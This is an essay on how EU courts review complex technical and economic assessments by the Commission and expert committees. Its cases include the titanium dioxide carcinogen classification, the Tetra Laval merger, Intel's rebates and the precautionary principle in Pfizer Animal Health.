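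### Technical judgment and political choice

Technical discretion is deciding what the evidence shows, such as whether a chemical causes tumours. Political discretion is deciding what to do about it, such as whether to ban the chemical, label it or leave it alone. Advocate General Léger drew this distinction in 2005, in a case on sugar imports. According to Kalintiri, he justified technical discretion by the complexity of the situations the institutions have to examine, and political discretion by the need to reconcile divergent interests.

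The two justifications support different kinds of restraint. Judges, however well they understand the science, have no better claim than the Commission to decide how much risk the public should accept, so it is sensible to leave that choice to the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. Judges therefore usually test policy choices against general principles such as proportionality, which requires a measure to go no further than necessary.

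Courts defer on technical questions because of the institution's expertise, so deference is justified only to the extent that the institution used that expertise. In the Munich microscope case, nothing showed that the Commission's experts knew the university's fields, so the judges had no demonstrated expertise to defer to when they reviewed the Commission's comparison. Courts therefore have good reason to check technical judgments more closely than political ones, at least by asking who did the analysis and what they considered.

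The boundary between scientific assessment and political choice is hard to draw when the science is uncertain. An expert committee that picks the most cautious of three usable figures makes a scientific estimate, but it also decides which way to err. The precautionary principle makes such choices more common because it lets institutions act on incomplete evidence. If a court treated every choice under uncertainty as political, it would hardly review science at all, because regulators rarely have complete evidence. The litigation over titanium dioxide brought this problem before both EU courts.

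### The titanium dioxide calculation

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, plastics, medicines and toys. In 2016 France's health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. A year later the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment agreed by consensus on a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen. The Commission adopted this classification in a regulation dated October 2019, for powders in which at least 1% of the material consists of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

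The classification depended largely on a rat experiment that Heinrich and colleagues published in 1995. They exposed female rats to about 10 milligrams of very fine titanium dioxide per cubic metre of air for 18 hours a day, five days a week, over two years. Thirteen of 100 exposed rats developed adenocarcinoma, a malignant lung tumour, compared with one of 217 unexposed rats. An older study had also found tumours, but only at 250 milligrams per cubic metre. That exposure left about 665 milligrams of dust in the rats' lungs, which the committee regarded as far more than a rat's lung can clear.

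Rats clear dust from their lungs with macrophages, cells that swallow particles and carry them off. When macrophages take in too much, they slow down and eventually stop, the lung becomes inflamed, and tumours can follow. Tumours in an overloaded lung may therefore show only the effect that a large amount of almost any dust would have on a rat. To judge the 1995 experiment, the committee had to estimate how full the macrophages had been.

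The committee used a method developed by the toxicologist Paul Morrow, who held that clearance slows significantly when particles fill 6% of the macrophages' volume and almost stops at about 60%. He put the total volume of macrophages in a rat's lungs at 25 cubic millimetres. The exposed rats had about 40 milligrams of titanium dioxide in their lungs after two years. Solid titanium dioxide has a density of 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimetre, so this amount takes up about 9.3 cubic millimetres, or 37% of the macrophages' volume. The committee rounded this to 40%, well below the 60% mark, and accepted the study.

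However, the individual particles were only 15 to 40 nanometres across, and particles that small tend to clump. Clumps contain gaps, so they are less dense than the solid material, and the same 40 milligrams fills more space. By the same arithmetic, the dust passes the 60% mark if its average density falls below about 2.7, which happens when gaps make up about 38% of each clump. For comparison, loosely poured balls of equal size leave roughly 40% of a container empty. Real clumps may pack more or less tightly, so this does not prove that the rats' lungs were overloaded, but it does show that the choice of density could reverse the result.

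Other evidence in the committee's opinion was also borderline. The exposed rats needed about 368 days to clear half the dust from their lungs, compared with 61 to 93 days for unexposed rats, and international test guidance discourages concentrations that raise this figure above about a year. The committee noted that Morrow's concept might not be generally accepted. It also argued that heavily exposed coal miners can carry as much dust, relative to lung size, as badly overloaded rats, so experiments that avoid overload could miss a danger to people.

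### The annulment and the appeal

The error in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) took too much work to establish to be manifest in the everyday sense. Manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide challenged a Commission regulation before the General Court. Five Member States, the Parliament, the Council and the chemicals agency supported the Commission. Five judges heard the case instead of the usual three, and they held two hearings six days apart in May 2022. They gave judgment that November, more than two and a half years after the Commission published the regulation.

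The General Court annulled the classification on two grounds, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). The first ground was that the committee had used the density of separate particles, which is always higher than that of clumps, and had failed to consider the characteristics of the tested particles, their tendency to clump and the larger volume that clumps occupy. Applying the AIUFFASS test, the Court held that the committee's finding that the overload was acceptable was "implausible". The Commission had made the same error by adopting the committee's view.

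The second ground was legal. The EU regulation on classifying chemicals allows this label only for a substance with the intrinsic property to cause cancer. The General Court read that as a property the substance has "in and of itself", but the danger here arose only from breathable particles of a certain size, and only in quantities large enough to overload the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025, Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, a commentary published by a law firm, quotes her view that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Where the science on a hazardous substance is uncertain, she argued, the regulation makes the Commission the final interpreter of the data. In her view, the General Court had annulled the classification only because it disagreed with the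 committee's choice of density, since it had acknowledged that the committee knew about the clumping. She accepted that the committee had not clearly explained that choice, but she said this did not prove that it had ignored a relevant fact. She would have allowed annulment if the chosen option had been scientifically impossible.

Kila objects that scientific impossibility is extremely difficult to prove. The firm's readers include companies that want to challenge regulators, but the objection is sound, because a figure can be possible and still badly supported. Under AIUFFASS, an applicant only has to show that the assessment is implausible.

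On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals, although it found that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review. The General Court had decided whether the committee's density value was appropriate, a question that required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). The Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the General Court had been entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

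Kila sets out the Court's reasoning in more detail. An institution with broad discretion must be able to show the judges that it exercised that discretion by considering every relevant factor. Nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had taken the clumping into account when it chose the density of single particles, and scientific uncertainty did not excuse it from doing so. The Court also rejected the argument that, because the regulation tells experts to weigh all the evidence together, judges may not treat one study as decisive. It reasoned that experts may give some evidence more weight. The first ground was enough to uphold the annulment, so the Court did not rule on what "intrinsic property" means, leaving the question open for other substances that harm people only in a particular form.

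### How far judges may go into a calculation

The Court of Justice agreed with its Advocate General that judges may not choose the density, but disagreed with her about what to infer from the committee's silence on clumping. She thought that a committee aware of clumping could have considered it without writing much about it. The Court required evidence of this in the committee's opinion. This makes the distinction it drew in Sytraval between inadequate reasons and an error of assessment less clear, because the Court treated a gap in the committee's explanation as evidence that its assessment was defective.

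The Court of Justice would probably have accepted the figure of 4.3 if the committee had explained that it considered the clumping but found no reliable measurement of how dense clumps are inside a rat's lung. The applicants would then have had to show that this explanation was implausible. The explanation would have been harder to defend under the General Court's reasoning, which treated the density of single particles as too high in any event. Experts who expect a challenge therefore have good reason to record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

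Bailleux, a legal scholar, criticises the Court for relying on conceptual distinctions that reveal its reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. The criticism has some merit, because recognising the clumping as a relevant factor requires some science, namely that clumps are less dense and that density determines volume. But that step is much smaller than choosing a value, and a judge can follow it from the formula. The distinction would be harder to maintain if the experts disagreed about whether a factor mattered. A court would then have to take sides on the science or accept the institution's view of what is relevant, which could leave little to review.

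Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented an industry association in the appeals, said the Court had confirmed that factual complexity does not prevent judicial review. That is correct, but the Court also held that the General Court had gone too far. *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, from the campaign group foodwatch, called the result a setback for public health and accused the industry of withholding adequate information about the finest forms of the substance. If that is true, companies could benefit in court from a gap in the evidence that they helped to create. The Court's approach partly guards against this, because a committee that lacks data can say so and explain how it dealt with the gap.

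### Is the review too weak?

Lawyers disagree about whether the manifest-error standard gives the Commission too much freedom. In *Judicial Review in European Union Competition Law*, Geradin and Petit (2010) found the General Court more restrained in cases on abuse of a dominant position than in those on mergers or anti-competitive agreements. They noted that no company had successfully challenged a Commission decision finding that it had abused its dominance in the previous decade. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce helped fund their work, and Geradin was a partner at a law firm as well as a professor.

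An unbroken run of defeats does not in itself prove that the judges were lax. The Commission takes few decisions of this kind and can choose cases it expects to win. Geradin and Petit mostly blame the legal tests for abuse, which they consider so unfavourable to dominant companies that the Commission can hardly fail to meet them. If the law requires the Commission to prove very little, a court can review its decision rigorously and still uphold it.

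The Intel case later supported that explanation. The Court of Justice sent it back because the General Court had not examined Intel's criticisms of the Commission's economic analysis. When the General Court did examine them, it partially annulled the Commission's decision. The manifest-error standard stayed the same, but the economic analysis now mattered more to the finding of abuse.

Geradin and Petit also rely on an economic argument that appeals improve decisions by correcting mistakes. This requires judges to be reasonably able to recognise mistakes, but they themselves cite American research suggesting that complex competition cases may be too difficult for generalist judges. They also report an argument that wrongly condemning a company is both more likely and more harmful than wrongly clearing one. Even if that is true in competition law, it doesn't carry over to public health, where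 a missing warning on a bag of pigment can lead to workers' deaths, while an unnecessary one reduces the manufacturer's sales.

Kalintiri thinks the test is stricter than its wording suggests. She looked at the faults that had led the courts to annul competition decisions and found four: getting the material facts wrong, overlooking a relevant factor, relying on an irrelevant factor that distorted the analysis, and failing to meet the standard of proof. None of these has to be obvious, and judges can look for the first two without forming their own view of the economics.

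The case law offers good evidence for this reading. In 2010 the General Court annulled the Commission's rejection of a complaint by independent watch repairers because the Commission had made an error in defining the market, a classic complex assessment. In Chalkor (2011), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the General Court cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. The titanium dioxide judgment is a useful test of Kalintiri's list because it came nine years after the list and did not concern competition. In that case, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because of the second of her four faults, the failure to consider a relevant factor.

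Her method is limited because annulments show which faults the courts are willing to act on, but not how often they miss faults or decide not to look for them. The rule that judges may not substitute their own assessment for the institution's also leaves them much room to disagree. In the titanium dioxide case, the General Court, the Advocate General and the Court of Justice all accepted that rule. The General Court found that the committee's density value was wrong, the Advocate General found no ground for annulment in the choice of that value, and the Court of Justice found that the committee had failed to show it had considered the clumping.

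The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Geradin and Petit describe an area of law where the Commission had little to prove, while Kalintiri describes what judges do when it has to prove something and its analysis falls short. The rules on classifying chemicals required reliable and acceptable studies, so the judges could ask whether anyone had properly checked the decisive study.

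## The Tetra Laval test of the evidence

The titanium dioxide classification failed because nothing showed that the expert committee had considered a relevant factor. Twenty years earlier, in Tetra Laval, a dispute over drinks packaging, the Court of Justice had set out what judges must check in the evidence behind a complex assessment.

### A carton maker buys a bottle-machine maker

Tetra Laval owns Tetra Pak, the world's largest maker of drinks cartons. On 27 March 2001 it bid for Sidel, a French company that led the world in machines for blowing PET plastic bottles. According to the Court of First Instance (2002), now the General Court, Tetra offered €50 a share and soon held about 95% of the shares. The merger rules let a public bid go ahead during the Commission's review as long as the buyer does not use its votes. Tetra therefore already owned Sidel when the Commission banned the deal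 on 30 October 2001. Three months later, the Commission ordered it to separate the two companies.

Because Tetra and Sidel mostly sold different products, the Commission's main concern was "leveraging", in which a company uses its strength in one market to win a neighbouring one. Tetra had 70–80% of the market for aseptic cartons, which keep milk and juice fresh without a fridge. Sidel had 60–70% of the market for fast machines that blow PET bottles. The Commission expected dairies and juice makers to start using PET bottles while still needing cartons for part of their output. It thought Tetra could then use tied sales or discounts to press them to buy Sidel's machines, until Sidel dominated its market. The Commission also thought Tetra would have less reason to keep carton prices low once it owned the leading supplier of the rival technology.

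Both arguments depended on how fast PET would spread. The figures below come from the text of the ban, which the European Commission (2004) later published, and from its *Case No COMP/M.2416* (2003), the decision that eventually cleared the deal.

| Product | PET share in 2000 | Commission's forecast for 2005 | Forecast by Tetra or its consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk and other liquid dairy | 0.5% | 9% | 2.6% (fresh products only) |
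| Juice | 0.5% | at least 20% | 1% |
| Fruit-flavoured drinks | 20% | 30% | about 22% |
| Iced tea and coffee | 25% | 30% | more than 30% |

The two sides were close on iced tea. For juice, the Commission predicted that PET's share would more than double every year for five years.

The General Court annulled the ban and the separation order on 25 October 2002. The judges accepted that leveraging was possible and that PET use would grow. They did not question the forecasts for iced tea and fruit-flavoured drinks, but they found those for milk and juice "not really very convincing". The Commission appealed on 8 January 2003. Five days later it cleared the deal, because a new investigation had found no better evidence for its forecast. Tetra had to give competitors access to a new bottle-blowing technology, which it had not mentioned in the first procedure.

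### What judges must check

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in case C-12/03 P on 15 February 2005. In paragraph 39 of the judgment, it accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters, but said that judges can still review how the Commission interpreted economic information. They must establish whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it contains all the information that the Commission has to take into account to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions the Commission drew from it.

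The Court did not check the Commission's forecast against each of these requirements separately, but the text of the ban makes that fairly easy to do.

The starting figures were accurate enough, since Tetra's own consultant had supplied them. The evidence for growth was less reliable. To show that dairies were moving to plastic, the Commission quoted a trade study's forecast of an "explosion" in sterile bottling, but admitted in a footnote that it did not know whether the study was about PET or HDPE, the cloudier plastic already common for milk. Another of the Commission's sources, a report by Warrick Research, was hard to reconcile with the prediction that PET would take a fifth of all juice. According to that report, sterile PET packaging cost 30–40% more than carton, would remain about 20% more expensive even at high volumes, and would therefore stay in "niche markets".

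The evidence also had gaps. The Commission conceded that its industry survey had not produced a clear picture of PET and carton costs, because most of the companies it asked could not give precise differences. Two iced tea producers had reported that PET was cheaper, by 25% and 33%, but they had compared 1.5-litre bottles with one-litre cartons, and iced tea does not need the same protection from oxygen and light as juice and long-life milk. The General Court also noted that the Commission had not explained why Tetra's competitors SIG and Elopak, which sold both types of packaging, would not gain customers if Tetra charged more for cartons.

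The third requirement was the hardest to meet, because even a correct growth forecast would not have been enough. The Commission had treated bottle-blowing machines for milk, juice and similar drinks as separate markets, in which Tetra's carton customers would be important buyers. The General Court rejected that division because the Commission had not rebutted Tetra's claim that adapting a standard machine for these drinks cost only about 5% of its price. Sidel would therefore have had to dominate a wider market covering machines for all drinks, where dairies and juice makers were less important buyers. In 2003 the Commission acknowledged that showing harm in this wider market would have required growth at least as strong as it had originally forecast.

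Most of the growth the Commission expected in PET packaging for juice would also come from replacing glass, with only limited switching from carton. This fitted poorly with its second argument, that PET was a serious threat to Tetra's cartons.

### Why forecasts call for closer review

In Tetra Laval, the Court of Justice treated the uncertainty of forecasts as a reason to demand strong evidence rather than to defer more to the Commission. In a cartel case, the Commission examines past events that have left documents and witnesses behind. In a merger case, it has to predict what will happen if it does not prohibit the merger, so the Court required it to carry out the analysis with great care. In a case like Tetra's, the prediction stretches far into the future and depends on the company choosing to behave in a certain way. The Court called these chains of cause and effect "dimly discernible,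 uncertain and difficult to establish", and concluded that the quality of the evidence was particularly important.

Arithmetic supports the Court, because an authority can have fairly good evidence for every step of a prediction and still be wrong about the result more often than not. The Commission's prediction had roughly five steps: PET spreads to milk and juice, carton customers buy PET machines, Tetra presses them to choose Sidel, competitors cannot respond, and Sidel becomes dominant. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance. For the chain to reach 50%, each step needs a probability of about 87%.

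Such figures are only illustrative, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of each step, and the authority may be able to show the same harm in a second way. But they show why a long chain requires better evidence even though the law does not set a higher standard of proof for it.

### The Commission's objection

The Commission argued on appeal that the General Court had raised the standard of proof by demanding "convincing evidence", when earlier case law had required "cogent and consistent" evidence. In the Commission's view, judges who applied the higher standard were using full power to decide the case themselves rather than reviewing its decisions.

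According to Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues (2005) in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update*, the Court of Justice held that the word "convincing" added nothing, since the essential function of evidence is to establish convincingly that a decision is right. This left open how convinced the judges have to be, which the Court settled only in later cases.

Advocate General Tizzano had taken the Commission's complaint more seriously, and thought the General Court had gone beyond checking facts and judged the merits of an economic assessment. According to a European Court of Justice press release on his Opinion (2004), he found that the General Court had extended its review too far, assessed the relevant factors incompletely or inaccurately, or given inadequate reasons on two issues: the growth of PET in dairy products and the cost of PET compared with carton. He still advised the Court to uphold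 the judgment because other grounds supported the annulment.

The Court of Justice rejected this criticism in two short paragraphs, according to Quack and colleagues. It treated the growth of PET as a matter of fact and held that the General Court could rely on various items in the Commission's own decision to establish it. That classification is doubtful. Bo Vesterdorf, who presided over the chamber that annulled the ban, suggested in a personal paper, *Judicial Review in EC Competition Law* (2005), that an issue is no longer one of pure fact when two reasonable people could disagree about the conclusion. By that test, a forecast of a bottle type's market share four years ahead is an assessment.

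The Commission also objected in its 2003 decision that the General Court had dealt with the independent studies but not with the Commission's own market investigation or the companies' internal documents. If that is right, the judges did not quite meet the standard of completeness they had set for the Commission. However, the Commission could use all that material again in its second investigation, and it still concluded that it could not prove the forecast to the standard the General Court had applied.

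Lawyers read the outcome differently. Quack and colleagues, whose firm had represented Tetra, concluded that the General Court would in practice have the last word on the Commission's use of evidence, because the Court of Justice would generally not entertain complaints that it had looked too closely. This has proved only partly true, since the Court of Justice did find in the titanium dioxide case that the General Court had gone too far, although it left the annulment in place. Vesterdorf thought the Tetra Laval judgment neither radical nor revolutionary, and pointed out that the Commission had accepted most of the requirements in its appeal. But he thought it might be a "slight tightening" of the manifest-error test, because judges now have to look for relevant factors that the Commission never mentioned. His concession that the test may have become stricter is more persuasive because he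 had an interest in presenting his own court's approach as orthodox.

### An error that changed nothing

Much of the conduct the Commission feared from Tetra would have been illegal, because EU law forbids dominant companies to abuse their position. A company that risks a large fine has less reason to tie its products together. The General Court therefore required the Commission to consider whether the illegality of the conduct, the likelihood of detection, action by the authorities and the possible penalties would deter Tetra.

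The Court of Justice agreed that illegality can be a relevant deterrent but found that the General Court had asked for too much. Requiring the Commission to study the laws of several legal systems and how strictly each is enforced would be too speculative and would defeat the purpose of merger control, which is to prevent harm before it happens. The requirement to consider all relevant information therefore does not oblige an institution to work through every consideration that might matter if the result would be a guess.

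The ban stayed annulled despite the mistake. Tetra had promised not to bundle its cartons with Sidel's machines, but the Commission had rejected this on principle because it preferred commitments that change the structure of a market, such as selling a business. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should have considered the promise. The predicted harm depended entirely on Tetra's future conduct, so a commitment about that conduct could have been an adequate remedy.

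Tizzano and the Court of Justice found different legal errors in the General Court's judgment. Tizzano thought the General Court had reviewed the growth forecast too closely, but he accepted its requirement on illegality. The Court of Justice accepted the review of the forecast and rejected the requirement. Both favoured upholding the annulment, so a ban that rests on a long chain of predictions can fail for several independent reasons.

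### From mergers to State aid and cartels

The wording of paragraph 39 is not limited to mergers or forecasts. In Lenzing (2007, case C-525/04 P), the Court of Justice applied it to State aid. Spanish public bodies had let Sniace, a maker of viscose fibres, reschedule debts that it repeatedly failed to pay. The Commission decided that this was not aid, because a private creditor trying to recover its money would have done the same. Sniace's Austrian competitor Lenzing challenged the decision, and the General Court found that the Commission had made a manifest error. Spain appealed and lost. The Court of Justice repeated the three requirements from Tetra Laval and added the duty of care from the Munich microscope case, which links the quality of the evidence to the way the institution collected it. Lenzing also shows that the test can help a company that wants the Commission to be stricter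 with another company.

Fines raised a different question, about human rights, because the Commission investigates and accuses the same companies it fines. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent tribunal. As Vesterdorf notes, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, has long accepted that an administrative authority can impose penalties if such a tribunal can effectively review them.

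The Strasbourg court explained in Menarini (September 2011) what that review must involve. Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a drug company, €6 million for fixing prices and sharing the market in diabetes tests. The court treated the fine as criminal in nature, so the reviewing judges needed the power to overturn the decision in all respects, on facts as well as on law. It found no breach because the Italian administrative courts had examined the authority's evidence and technical choices and could have changed the fine, even though they formally reviewed only the legality of such decisions. One judge dissented because he thought the Italian courts' review of those technical choices was too weak.

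Ten weeks later the Court of Justice ruled on similar complaints in Chalkor and KME, brought by companies that the Commission had fined for copper tube cartels. The companies argued that the General Court had deferred so much to the Commission that it had denied them an effective remedy. The Court of Justice quoted the Tetra Laval requirements and held that EU review satisfies the right to a fair trial, because judges can assess the evidence, annul the decision and alter the fine. The companies lost because the Court found that the General Court had carried out a full review, although it had often referred to the Commission's discretion.

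In both Menarini and the copper tube cases, the courts looked at what the reviewing judges had done and gave little weight to how the judges had described it. That is sensible, but it gives judges no strong reason to stop using deferential language, and companies may find it hard to tell from a judgment whether the deference was real. Laguna de Paz also supports thorough review because it protects citizens' rights as well as the legal order. The argument is strongest for fines, since a merger ban is not a criminal penalty, however much it costs the companies.

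### More likely than not

The Tetra Laval test concerns the quality of evidence, while the standard of proof concerns how probable the evidence must make the conclusion. Suppose two weather forecasters both give a 60% chance of rain, one from satellite images and several independent models, the other from the look of the sky. Both have said that rain is more likely than not, but only the first has evidence that would pass the Tetra Laval test. Requiring a 90% chance would raise the standard of proof, which even good evidence might not meet.

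Tetra Laval left open whether the Commission needs stronger proof to ban a merger than to clear one. Advocate General Tizzano thought that in the "grey area" where the effects are hard to foresee, the Commission should clear the deal. He pointed out that the law deems a merger cleared if the Commission misses its deadline, and that the authorities can still act later against a company that abuses a dominant position. The Commission objected that this amounted to a presumption in favour of mergers.

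The Court of Justice settled in Impala (2008, case C-413/06 P) that the same standard of proof applies to decisions banning and clearing mergers. Bertelsmann and Sony had combined their recorded music businesses. The Commission first raised objections to the deal but then cleared it, and the General Court annulled the clearance after a challenge by an association of independent record companies. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It held that the law presumes neither that a merger is harmful nor that it is harmless, and that the Commission must decide according to the outcome it considers most likely.

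The General Court nevertheless applied a higher standard in CK Telecoms. In 2016 the Commission had stopped the owner of the British mobile network Three from buying its competitor O2, a purchase that would have reduced the number of British networks from four to three. In 2020 the General Court annulled the ban and required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition, which it called stricter than "more likely than not". In July 2023 the European Court of Justice set the judgment aside because that standard did not follow from the Merger Regulation, and sent the case back to the General Court.

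In *CK Telecoms*, the EU Court of Justice sided with the European Commission's approach to mergers. A note by the law firm White & Case explains that the Commission still needs a "cogent and consistent body of evidence", but because it is predicting the future, it cannot be required to show more than that the harm is more likely than not. According to LexBlog, the same balance of probabilities applies when the Commission finds that a merger would not harm competition.

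Uncertainty about the future is therefore a reason to demand better evidence, as in Tetra Laval, and a reason not to demand near certainty, as in CK Telecoms. The two are compatible because better evidence about a forecast often shows only that the odds are 60 to 40. If the law required 90%, the Commission could hardly ever prevent a harm that had not yet begun.

Chillin'Competition's commentary on the judgment, *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), found no departure from Tetra Laval on either review or proof. It noted that much of the appeal concerned the details of the decision, and that the Court of Justice kept returning to the idea that the General Court had distorted the Commission's analysis. Judges who examine evidence closely therefore face a second limit. They must report the Commission's reasoning correctly before they can find that the evidence does not support the Commission's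 conclusion.

### How deep the review can go

In the Intel case, the General Court checked the Commission's calculations customer by customer. In 2009 the Commission had found that Intel gave computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. To show that this could shut out AMD, the Commission used the as-efficient-competitor test, which calculates whether a rival with the same costs as Intel could have matched the rebates without selling at a loss.

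A simplified example with invented figures shows how the test works. A computer maker needs 100 chips at $100 each, and Intel takes $5 off every chip if the maker buys all 100 from Intel, for a total of $9,500. Suppose the maker needs at least 90 Intel chips because its own customers ask for them. If it buys the other 10 from a rival, it loses the rebate on all the Intel chips and pays Intel $9,000. To match Intel's offer, the rival can charge no more than $500 for the 10 chips, or $50 each. If a chip costs $60 to make, even an equally efficient rival cannot compete without selling at a loss.

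Now suppose the maker needs only 80 Intel chips. If it buys the other 20 elsewhere, it pays Intel $8,000, so the rival can charge up to $1,500 for those 20, or $75 each, and make a profit. With the rebate and costs unchanged, the result depends on the contestable share, the part of its needs that the customer could realistically buy from someone else. In this example, the result reverses at a contestable share of 12.5%.

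At first the General Court did not check these calculations, because it considered loyalty rebates by a dominant company unlawful by their nature. After the Court of Justice sent the case back, the General Court checked them and found that the Commission had not adequately established the contestable share for Dell. For the Japanese computer maker NEC, the Commission had extended the result for a single quarter to the whole period without justification. For HP, it had not shown that the rebates could exclude a rival throughout the period of the alleged infringement. The General Court annulled the finding on rebates and the entire fine.

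The Commission appealed, alleging procedural irregularities, errors of law and distortion of the evidence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in October 2024. This ended the litigation over the 2009 decision, but not over the new fine of 2023.

The General Court could go this far without replacing the Commission's assessment with its own or finding the true contestable share for Dell. It only had to find that the Commission had not proved the share it used, because a company accused of breaking the law gets the benefit of the doubt. Merging companies do not get that benefit, so the Commission can ban a deal despite real doubt if the evidence is sound and harm is the more likely outcome.

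## Precaution in the Pfizer Animal Health judgment

The Commission can ban a merger only if it shows that harm is more likely than not. Regulators of food, medicines and chemicals often have to decide on weaker evidence, because people may already be ill by the time anyone can show that harm is likely. The precautionary principle lets EU institutions act against a risk before anyone has fully proved that it is real or serious. The EC Treaty, then in force, named the principle only in its provisions on environmental policy and did not define it. The General Court set out the conditions for using it in two judgments of 11 September 2002 on antibiotics in animal feed, Pfizer Animal Health (T-13/99) and Alpharma (T-70/99).

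### Why feed for pigs worried doctors

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to the feed of pigs, poultry and calves to make the animals gain weight faster and eat less. They had used one of these growth promoters, virginiamycin, for more than thirty years. Pfizer Animal Health, its only producer worldwide, made it in Belgium and sold it as Stafac.

Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that also includes human medicines, though doctors did not prescribe virginiamycin itself. French doctors had prescribed one streptogramin, pristinamycin, for thirty years. Another, Synercid, was new and not yet authorised in the Community. Few patients received either drug, but specialists expected to need them against *Enterococcus faecium* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, two bacteria that can cause dangerous infections in hospital patients with weak immune systems.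 The main treatment for these infections was vancomycin, and more and more strains were becoming resistant to it.

A low dose of virginiamycin kills sensitive bacteria in an animal's gut and leaves resistant ones to multiply. The fear was that these bacteria, or their resistance genes, could then pass to people, for example through food. Bacteria that resist one streptogramin can also resist others, so Synercid might also fail in a patient whose infection no longer responded to vancomycin.

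Most specialists accepted some link between growth promoters and resistance in humans, but they blamed resistance mainly on the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine. They disagreed about how likely resistance was to pass from animals to humans and how much this mattered. According to the Spanish text of the judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (Tribunal de Primera Instancia, 2002, paragraph 41), the parties agreed that nobody had proved such a transfer for streptogramins when the Council acted.

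### Denmark's ban and the committee's advice

On 15 January 1998 Denmark told the Commission that it would ban virginiamycin in feed from the next day. The safeguard clause in the EU directive on feed additives let a Member State suspend an authorised additive if new information showed that it was dangerous. Denmark's state veterinary laboratory had reported that the resistance gene satA occurred in bacteria from animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people. It conceded that there was no serious risk to public health at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, but it was concerned that they might need them later.

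Pfizer replied that the Danish studies were preliminary and methodologically flawed, and that new data on bacteria from human patients contradicted the theory. The Commission consulted its expert advisers, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which gave its opinion on 10 July 1998. SCAN found no new evidence that resistance had moved from animals to bacteria in the human gut, and it did not think the Danish data justified an urgent ban. Danish monitoring had found no cases of vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium*, so doctors there would not need streptogramins for some years. In France and the United States, which allowed streptogramins on farms and in hospitals, the growth promoter had not affected the use of pristinamycin. SCAN firmly believed that any future risk would not materialise before scientists could complete a full assessment, and that monitoring would reveal a significant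 rise in resistance.

A week later Denmark presented a new experiment in which the satA gene had passed between strains of *E. faecium* in the guts of laboratory rats. Denmark argued that this supported the theory that resistance could pass from animals to people under natural conditions. In November the committee noted in one sentence that the study brought no new information.

The institutions also had a deadline, because Sweden, which had joined the EU in 1995, could keep its own restrictions on antibiotics in feed only until the end of 1998. Sweden had asked the Community to withdraw the growth promoters everywhere. The Commission proposed a ban, but a committee of national representatives could not reach a decision, so the proposal went to the Council of ministers from the Member States. On 17 December 1998 the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98, which withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin,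 bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate but left four other antibiotics on the market. Countries that had not already banned the withdrawn substances could use them until 30 June 1999, and the Commission had to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000 in light of new research.

Pfizer sued on 18 January 1999, and the ban stayed in force throughout the case because the court's president refused to suspend it. The Council argued that Pfizer had no standing to challenge a measure of general application. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, agreed that being the world's only producer did not give Pfizer standing, because the ban applied to anyone who might make the substance (paragraph 89). It nevertheless admitted Pfizer's action, as well as one brought by Alpharma, the maker of bacitracin zinc. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) explains that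 Alpharma's action was admissible because the ban had cut off a procedure in which the company was seeking a new authorisation and had procedural guarantees. Pfizer had also applied for new authorisations, in September 1998.

### From suspicion to a ban in five steps

The companies accused the Council of trying to eliminate all risk and of putting political expediency before science. The General Court answered by setting out what the precautionary principle allows and requires. Its reasoning is the same in both judgments, at paragraphs 139 to 163 of Pfizer and 152 to 176 of Alpharma. The paragraph numbers in the list are from Pfizer.

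1. An institution may act before anyone has fully shown how real or serious a risk is (139). It does not have to wait for the harm to occur, because the principle exists to prevent it.
2. It may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (143). The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it (144).
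3. It may not make zero risk the test (145). Nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk, so such a test would justify banning all of them.
4. Scientists must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow (154–163). They identify and describe the hazard, estimate people's exposure to it, and characterise the resulting risk. The institution must entrust this work to experts whose advice meets standards of excellence, independence and transparency. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, the institution may still act on the data it has (160–161).
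5. The institution, and not its experts, decides what level of risk is unacceptable for society and what to do about it (151–153 and 161–163). It may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a delay. It must aim for a high level of health protection, but not necessarily the highest that is technically possible.

Scientists carry out the risk assessment, and the political authority is responsible for risk management, which means deciding what to do. The authority still needs enough technical knowledge to understand what the experts tell it. It must have the scientific assessment before it adopts a measure, because the court described that assessment as a safeguard against arbitrary measures.

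These conditions differ from the standard of proof in merger cases because the institution has to support the claim that a risk exists, not that harm is likely. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge may put the chance of collapse that year at 2%. She does not expect the bridge to fall, but she can explain why the crack raises the chance. The precautionary principle would let the authorities close the bridge on her evidence, but not because a resident has a bad feeling about it.

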